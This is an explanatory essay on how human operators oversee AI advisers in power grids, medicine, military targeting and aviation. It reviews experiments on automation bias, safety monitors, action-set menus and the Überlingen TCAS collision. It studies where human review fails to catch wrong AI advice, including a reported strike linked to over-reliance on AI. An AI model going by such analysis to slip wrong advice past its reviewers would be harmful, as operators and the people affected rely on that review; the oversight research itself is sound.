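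The first deployment also showed that people can absorb only so many options. Operators must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it, so a new set every day would have overloaded them. The full calculation also took too long. TenneT therefore switched to a fixed shortlist, which the simulator checks against each day's forecast. Staff analyse past days to find better plans and update the list perhaps once a month, after going through the new plans with operators.

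A shortlist based on past days is least likely to help on an unusual day. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts. During one congestion event that no forecast had predicted, a senior operator isolated part of the grid to redirect the power. This fix, which operators called "quick and dirty", relieved the overload but temporarily put the grid at greater risk. Forecasts ran only every one to three hours, and operators spent much of their time comparing them with live measurements by hand.

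Koster also learned that operators sometimes temporarily accept N-1 loads of 100 to 120 percent, depending on how well the line can cool. A table that shows these loads in red lets operators make that judgement, but a monitor that removed every such plan would prevent it.

Operators may also refuse a plan for reasons that are not built into the software. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed configurations to operators and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. They turned the answers into further constraints for the software. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also suggest letting GridOptions operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's, which the version they examined does not allow.

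### What a menu can leave out

An operator can compare only the options on the screen, so a menu can mislead by omitting a useful option, even if every number shown is correct. This can happen when software ranks plans by a weighted sum of their scores. Suppose plan A scores 0 for overloads and 10 for switching, plan B scores 10 and 0, and plan C scores 6 and 6, where lower is better. Many operators would want to see C as a compromise, but it never ranks first. If the weights add up to 1, C's total is always 6, while A or B always totals 5 or less. GridOptions reduces this problem by keeping several of the top-ranked plans for each set of weights.

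A search can also miss the best plans. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues measured this in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026), using data from one highly congested day in the Dutch grid. They treated consecutive hours with the same configuration as one block, which reduced the number of combinations enough to find every best trade-off within set bounds. A plan counts as a best trade-off if no other plan beats it on one objective without being worse on another. They found 83 of these in less than three minutes, after the line loads were calculated.

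They then ran an evolutionary search, which improves plans by repeatedly combining and altering them. With its best settings, the search found 9 of the 83 trade-offs in half an hour. It did not find a plan without overloads under any settings, although such plans existed and one needed only a single switch during the day. An operator who saw only the plans from this search would have concluded that overloads were unavoidable, and might have paid power stations to change their output unnecessarily. Groeneveld and colleagues did not test GridOptions itself. Their calculation used the simplified power-flow model, so the plans would still need a full check.

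### Every action that keeps the best outcome open

A theory paper from 2025 offers a precise rule for what a menu should contain. Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *Runtime Consultants*, define a program that watches a system and recommends next actions without ever blocking or changing one. It starts from a value function, which scores every possible course of events. After the events so far, u, the best value still achievable is:

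μ(u) = the highest value of any course of events that begins with u

The consultant recommends next actions that begin a course of action with this value. A "strong" consultant lists all of them, while a "weak" one may arbitrarily leave some out.

Suppose a plant operator can start pump A, B or C. With A or B, the plant can still reach full output by evening, but with C it can reach only 80 percent. A weak consultant might list only A, while a strong consultant lists both A and B, so if A is unavailable, the operator can start B and still reach full output. If the operator starts C anyway, the consultant recommends actions that keep 80 percent achievable, as a car's navigation system finds a new route after a missed turn.

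Fisman and Sudit prove that strong consultants do not exist for every kind of goal. One does exist when a course of action is valued by its worst moment. This suits safety, because the goal can then be to keep the smallest margin as large as possible. Most consultants take the same short time at every step, however long the system has been running. But the theory requires a model of what each action can lead to, and it does not cover how people use the advice. A strong consultant also leaves out any action that is even slightly worse than the best, even though an operator may have good reasons to prefer one.

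### Action sets

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an AI model scores every possible action. The operator must choose from a set of the highest-scoring actions, which includes near-best actions as well as the best one. The operator does not have to work out when to trust the AI, because the size of the set determines how much is left to human judgement.

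The system first rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Any other action a, with rescaled score q(a), enters the set if:

q(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

The best action is always in the set. The parameter ε (epsilon), between 0 and 1, sets how far an action's score may fall below the best score. W is a small random bonus, drawn again each time.

Suppose five actions score 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.6 and 0. If the bonus is negligible, ε = 0.1 admits the first two, ε = 0.2 admits the first three, and ε = 1 admits all five. At ε = 0, only the highest-scoring action remains, so the AI in effect decides alone.

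The bonus makes it easier to find a good ε. A tiny change in ε could otherwise add an action to many sets at once, but Straitouri and colleagues prove that with the bonus, the average result changes only gradually as ε changes. A search can therefore test the middle of each range of values, discard ranges that do clearly worse, and divide the rest into smaller ones.

In a test of the system, 1,600 people recruited online each played ten rounds of a wildfire game. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles, some on fire. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and then the fire could spread from the other burning tiles to their neighbours. The system faded the tiles outside the action set, and players could not select them. The AI was a neural network trained on the game, and it played far better than people did alone.

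With the best ε, about 0.1, players scored 29.65 percent better than people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31 percent better than the AI. The score counts tiles that catch fire as losses, so players lost roughly 30 percent fewer tiles than people who chose freely. Most of this reduction came from keeping players away from poor moves. Their small advantage over the AI is more surprising, since they were much weaker than it. This suggests that when the AI rates several moves almost equally, people can sometimes tell which is better.

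The advantage over the AI was statistically significant, but the researchers chose the best ε using the same games in which they measured that advantage, which may have exaggerated it a little. They acknowledge that a toy game may not represent real work. The players were not firefighters, and they lost only points for a mistake. The system used the same ε in every situation, although allowing more freedom in some situations than in others might work better.

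For an adviser that must respect safety limits, the larger problem is that the system chose actions for reward, not safety. Straitouri and colleagues say that high-stakes uses would need to account for safety. Because of the rescaling, the best action always scores 1, even if every action is dangerous, so the set is never empty and the operator gets no warning. A designer would have to remove unsafe actions before scoring the rest. Scoring first could leave an empty set even when safe actions with lower scores were available.

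### When the right action is missing

If operators can choose only from the set of options the AI shows, their chance of choosing correctly is the chance that the set contains the right action multiplied by the chance that they pick it when it is there. Suppose an operator working alone is right 70 percent of the time. If the set contains the right action 95 percent of the time, and the operator picks it in 85 percent of those cases, the operator will be right about 81 percent of the time.

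Now suppose that one situation in a hundred involves something absent from the AI's training, and that in those cases the set contains the right action only half the time. Even a perfect operator could then be right in at most 50 percent of them, and this operator would be right in about 43 percent. These cases would lower the overall average by less than half a percentage point, so a trial that measures average performance, as the wildfire study did, would hardly detect them, even though they may be the cases in which a wrong action does the most harm.

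Whether a set of options leaves out safe actions depends on how the designer builds it. A solution space diagram excludes only velocities that would break the separation limit, so it shows every safe velocity if its data are right. A score-based set also excludes safe actions that the AI scores too low. On Flight 232, for example, such an AI would probably have given steering with the engines a very low score.

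The obvious remedy is to let operators choose an action outside the set, perhaps after confirming that they mean to, and have a safety monitor test it. GridOptions in effect allows this, because its operators can ignore the shortlist and devise their own plan. But the wildfire players did better because they could not make most of their usual mistakes, and this remedy would make some of those mistakes possible again. The game did not let players choose outside the set, so its results cannot show how much of the improvement would remain if they could.

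## Whether people catch wrong advice

A safety monitor stops advice that would break a limit, but the operator has to catch advice that is wrong and still within the limits. People who rely on a responsible person to catch these errors expect operators to do so often enough to matter. Many people who would rather certify the AI adviser, or replace its recommendation with a display of options, doubt that operators will catch enough of them.

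Whether the operator's review improves the result depends on three rates:

- e is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- c is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator catches and corrects.
- r is the share of good recommendations that the operator spoils by changing them.

The error rate of the adviser and operator together is then:

joint error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Suppose the adviser is wrong 5 percent of the time. If an operator catches 60 percent of the errors but wrongly overrides 3 percent of the correct advice, the joint error rate is 4.85 percent, barely lower than the 5 percent from always following the advice. If the operator catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly overrides 1 percent of the correct advice, the joint rate falls to 1.95 percent.

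Rearranging the formula shows that review lowers the error rate only if r is less than ec ÷ (1 − e). For an operator who catches 60 percent of errors, this threshold falls quickly as the adviser improves:

| Adviser's error rate | Share of good advice the operator can spoil before review does net harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

If an adviser is wrong only 1 percent of the time, an operator who wrongly overrides 3 percent of its good advice would more than triple the error rate.

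The formula assumes that every recommendation is either right or wrong, that the operator replaces each caught error with the right action, and that all errors do equal harm. The last assumption matters most for safety. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled recommendation, the threshold for an adviser with a 5 percent error rate rises from 3.2 to 32 percent, so a reviewer who often spoils correct recommendations can still be worth having. The formula also treats c and r as fixed, although operators may check less carefully when errors are rare. Both rates have to be measured in experiments.

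### Students who followed the aid against their gauges

Much of the research on automation bias goes back to an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. In the experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map.

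Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave the wrong instruction six times.

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not report, while students without an aid missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, and only one student followed none of the six. In the formula, c was therefore 35 percent, although students could have caught every error by checking a perfectly reliable instrument.

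The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But the aid was right 88 percent of the time, so the students added almost nothing to its accuracy.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

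### Doctors given wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments are in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

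| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a qualified reviewer will catch wrong advice.

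Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

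Physicians in the trial earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence they listed for and against each one, their final choice and the next steps they proposed, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Those given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, while those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3 percent. These averages cover all six cases, so if the three flawed recommendations caused the entire difference, it was about twice as large in those cases. Viewing the recommendations was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

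Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information ordinarily has this effect. A doctor who hears a wrong diagnosis from a colleague may also do worse, and no group in the trial received the same errors from a human. The trial therefore cannot show that physicians deferred to ChatGPT because it was a machine. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports the reply. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people wrote all the advice in that experiment, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy under either label.

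This is a good objection to calling the effect automation bias, and it suggests that training should not focus on teaching people to distrust machines. But a hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI adviser's errors still has a problem, because the doctors miss them whatever the cause. An AI adviser can also repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only a few people.

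The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when they viewed AI favourably or when a correction took extra work. Requiring a written reason for every refusal would therefore probably lower c.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

Operators miss some wrong advice, and they also override some good advice. Experiments that measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together capture both effects. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an operator does.

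The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Pairs of a person and an AI did better than the person alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The pairs outperformed both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in both:

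| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, people working with the AI were wrong 10 percent of the time, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors, even if they never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In the hotel review task, they changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

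This complicates the case for human oversight. Organisations have the most reason to adopt an AI adviser when it outperforms their staff, which is also when an operator's review is most likely to reduce accuracy. But the experiments measure average performance, so they give every error the same weight. They also leave out much of what an operator contributes, because someone sorting bird pictures has no information that the AI lacks.

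More capable AI has not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier review. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results also included AI working alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, but the close match with their earlier result makes a large error less likely.

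Some of the difficulty may come from advice that the operator cannot question. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed data from 1,621 people who received fixed AI advice with explanations. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. They did better on questions the AI got right, but overall they achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the improvement possible for someone who always knew which answer to trust.

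In a second dataset, 667 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and morality, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with a much weaker model. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so copying its answers cannot explain all of the improvement.

The two datasets involved different people and questions, so they do not prove that conversation caused the difference. Conversation also takes time, so the result matters mainly for advisers used in planning, such as SMART, where staff could question a recommendation before deciding.

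### What explanations change

The FDA's independent-review test assumes that a doctor who can see the basis of a recommendation can judge it. The evidence for this is mixed. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the gain from working with AI, compared with working alone, was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

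Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared formats for AI advice in a randomised experiment, published in 2026 as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

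Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right.

Radiologists caught more of GPT-4's errors when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw a ranked list, but no more than when they saw only a diagnosis. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, they followed it in 30 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25 to 31 percent with a diagnosis alone. With a ranked list, they followed it in 63 to 80 percent of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. These percentages are based on few cases, since GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format.

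The advice was also more accurate in the step-by-step format, with 80 percent of diagnoses correct against 75 percent in the bare format. The step-by-step format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It disappeared in a comparison limited to cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but that comparison left out many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

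The result for the list also matters to anyone who wants to show operators several options. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of named diagnoses makes doctors less likely to consider diagnoses that aren't on it. But a ranked list still recommends its first entry, so the study did not test Miller's evaluative AI, which makes no recommendation.

Other experiments are less favourable to step-by-step reasoning. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, advice from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose blood disorders but did not help specialists. Biased answers removed much of the benefit, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

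According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This rule fits many of the results above. The controllers had such a check when the display linked each forbidden zone to an aircraft on the radar, and they found faults in the advice more easily. A doctor reading a fluent paragraph about a rare disease may have no quick way to test it.

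### Whether the ability lasts

Operators who catch errors well when they start using an adviser may become worse at it over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to monitor the system and step in when it fails. Operators who seldom control the plant themselves lose the skill they need in an emergency through lack of practice. They also find it hard to keep watching a display where almost nothing happens.

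Bainbridge also pointed out that when a computer decides faster or weighs more variables than a person can, the operator cannot check its reasoning and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This problem applies directly to AI advisers. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

An AI adviser leaves the action to the operator, so it should preserve manual skill better than full automation does. But it takes away practice in noticing problems and working out what to do, the skills the operator needs to recognise bad advice.

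The first study of this effect in colonoscopy appeared in 2025. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to a summary by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average.

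Zhou points out several weaknesses. The study was observational, and the two groups differed in their proportions of women and sedated patients. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but others may have remained. They also did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which can strongly affect how much doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

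Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, so the tool may instead have changed how they look at the screen. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was marking growths.

Evidence from Japan points the other way. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) discusses a study in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after they began using AI polyp detection. The doctors' adenoma detection improved, and the improvement persisted in examinations without AI. But with AI, they found fewer large adenomas than without it, and they found invasive cancer at less than half the rate. The comment suggests that the tool may have distracted them with trivial growths. This study was also observational.

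*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a later review, also calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

Whether using AI makes doctors worse at working without it affects how to read other trials. In a review of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without. If it does, part of that difference could come from poorer unaided examinations instead of better aided ones. A hospital can check this for its own staff by regularly measuring their performance with the tool switched off.

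### The Minab school strike

Reports of over-reliance on AI also come from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

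Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

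A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people may have reviewed targets at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful reviewer with the same information might also have approved the target. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was bad data, over-reliance on AI or both.

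### Remedies that researchers have measured

**Confidence signals.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Each rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families.

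The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or large. Because physicians saw both signals together, the trial cannot show which one helped. Unlike the confidence displays in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, the traffic light came from other models rather than the adviser itself. It may therefore catch errors the adviser makes with high confidence, unless the other models make the same mistake.

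Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which makes warnings look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a warning light turns red for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of correct ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, 89 percent of the red lights are justified. If 5 percent are wrong, only 30 percent of the red lights are justified, and operators may learn to ignore them.

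**Deciding before seeing the advice.** According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the general public, and found low rates of automation bias, measured as cases in which people gave their own answer, saw wrong AI advice and switched to it. The rate was 9.0 percent for the public and 3.9 percent for the cadets. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions far more often, but they had a different task and had to respond at once, so deciding first may explain only part of the difference.

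In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a test with 70 clinicians to see whether it was better to look at a customised GPT-4's analysis before or after giving their own. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, who scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

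These results are compatible with the case for deciding first. The researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored about 90 percent, so clinicians gained by relying on it. Deciding first protects an operator against bad advice but loses some of the benefit of good advice, so it is worthwhile only if the adviser's errors are frequent or harmful enough.

The trial also exposed a flaw in the method, which was that when clinicians answered first, the AI could read their answers before producing its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3 percent when the AI did. A designer who wants an independent second opinion needs to hide the operator's answer from the AI until both have finished.

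**Training and practice on planted errors.** Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. After ordinary training, they followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, which raised c, the share of wrong instructions not followed, from 36 to 57 percent. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one or giving them a partner. None of these measures, including the training on automation bias, reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid gave no prompt.

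Seeing an aid fail can also change how people use it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), gave 24 people an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had received wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, though not always completely. The experiment was small, but the task closely resembled a plant operator's work.

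Planted errors can also supply the numbers for the formula at the start. If a plant inserts 100 wrong recommendations into simulator sessions over a year and operators catch 80, it can estimate c at 80 percent, give or take about 8 points. Good recommendations in the same sessions give an estimate of r. Both estimates will be too favourable if operators know that a session is a test, so supervisors might instead plant errors during normal work, but only where they can withdraw the advice before anyone acts on it.

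## Who should have the last word, and when a machine should act without asking

Practice on planted errors helps operators who have time to check a recommendation. A pilot with half a minute to avoid a collision can check very little, and may be hearing the opposite instruction from someone else. Designers and regulators therefore have to decide in advance which instruction takes priority, and when the system should act without approval.

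### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were heading for the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev was taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing had two pilots on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS II, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

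Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, found in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the controller had lost most of his usual support. He was working alone at two radar screens while his colleague rested, and a delayed flight to another airport took up his attention. Because of maintenance, he had no visual conflict alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone system was also off. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him but could not get through.

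| Seconds to collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS II: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS II: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS II: "Climb, climb"; the crew, who have just begun to descend, continue down | TCAS II: "Descend, descend"; the pilot obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | |
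| 22 | | TCAS II: "Increase descent"; the pilot descends faster |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS II: "Increase climb" | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duty on that flight had pointed out the TCAS II instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot questioned this, but the controller's second instruction interrupted the discussion. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

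Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS II advisories could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same source. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have worked if TCAS II had not reacted. In *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, the appendices to the BFU report, Switzerland added that simulations showed the two advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. TCAS II can reverse an advisory, but only under strict conditions, such as a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending together and never met those conditions.

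The Tupolev crew had been discussing the other aircraft on their display for almost two minutes before the advisory. They had noticed the danger, but their rules were unclear about whether to follow the controller or TCAS. Their flight manual put the controller's instructions first and called TCAS an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide described it as a backup to air traffic control, and international procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews using clearer American guidance.

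Russia disputed part of the BFU's account, arguing that the crew could not follow the advisory to climb because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above them at 36,000. This helps explain why they kept descending, but the first "Climb" came earlier, when they had barely left 36,000 feet.

### Why the advisory now comes first

In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction. Many countries, including Britain, now require this by law. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the same duty as the FAA's guidance.

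This order exists because TCAS II has better information in the last half-minute. The two units coordinate their advice and update it far more often than a controller's radar refreshes. The Zurich controller could not have seen the Boeing descending until his screen updated, 16 seconds after the advisory. The BFU also argued that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS II.

Letting each crew use its own judgement cannot work in such an encounter, because the safe choice for one crew depends on what the other does. The crews have no time to agree, so someone has to decide beforehand which instruction takes priority and teach this to everyone involved. The same applies to a plant where an AI adviser recommends less coolant while a supervisor orders more. If one person controls the pump and another the valve, and they follow different instructions, the result may be worse than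 if both had followed either one.

The rule gives TCAS II precedence for one kind of decision, over a short period, because it has the better data. It does not justify giving machines precedence over people in every case. There is no comparable reason to give a planning tool such as SMART precedence over a controller who can see that a sector is filling up.

### Pilots who still do not follow the rule

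A clear rule does not guarantee a correct response. Learmount reports a near miss in which a Boeing 767 pilot followed a controller's instruction to climb instead of an advisory to descend. An Airbus A319 was climbing in response to its own advisory, and the two aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to examine how often pilots respond correctly. Pilots correctly flew between 38 and 55 percent of the 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, depending on how and when the response was measured. For advisories to climb or descend, the figure never exceeded 33 percent.

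By the more lenient of the study's two methods, about 40 percent of responses to climb and descend advisories went in the right direction but were too slow or too weak, and around 5 percent went the wrong way. The timings are imprecise because the radar data updated only every four seconds, and the study did not examine the pilots' reasons. Even so, the results cast doubt on safety cases that assume pilots respond promptly and accurately.

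Airbus responded to the Überlingen mid-air collision by letting the autopilot fly the collision-avoidance advisory while the crew monitor it. Airbus's *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) says this avoids excessive or incorrect reactions by the crew. In a trial described in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*, the automatic response began within four seconds.

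This change takes very little authority from pilots, since the rules already require them to follow the advisory at once. A false advisory would do the same harm whether the pilot or the autopilot followed it. But the feature has spread slowly. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, only about a third of Airbus A330s and A320-family aircraft were using it in September 2021, although Airbus had built it into all new A330s since 2012 and all new A320s since 2017.

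### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing also disagree about what a computer should do when the pilot's own command would take the aircraft outside its safe envelope.

Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has used hard limits. In normal operation, the flight computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, banking it beyond 67 degrees, or pulling more than about 2.5 times the force of gravity. If a hill appears ahead, the pilot can pull the stick fully back, and the computers will give the steepest climb the aircraft can safely fly. Airbus argues that this makes emergency manoeuvres faster, because the pilot does not have to find the limit by feel.

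Boeing uses soft limits on its 777 and 787. The controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go beyond it. Boeing reasons that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot should be able to risk damaging the aircraft to avoid something worse.

Airbus says that envelope protections on the latest generation of airliners have cut loss-of-control accidents by 90 percent compared with the generation before. This is good evidence for computer protection in general, but it does not show that hard limits are better than soft ones, because Airbus's statistics include the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, in the same generation. Other improvements in newer aircraft could also account for some of the difference.

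Individual accidents show how each design can help. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese. Its captain landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. American investigators found that the aircraft's protections let him pull the stick fully back without risk of a stall, but also kept the nose from rising as far as he wanted just before the aircraft touched the water.

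Supporters of Boeing's approach often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet near San Francisco in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, twice what a hard limit would have allowed. They damaged the aircraft but landed it, and everyone survived. But that 747 had no computerised limits of either kind, and an Airbus-style limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

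Each design can also do harm. In July 2013 the crew of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 let the speed fall too low on the approach to San Francisco, believing that the automatic throttle would maintain it. The aircraft hit a sea wall and three people died. An Airbus would probably have added full thrust by itself before the speed fell that low.

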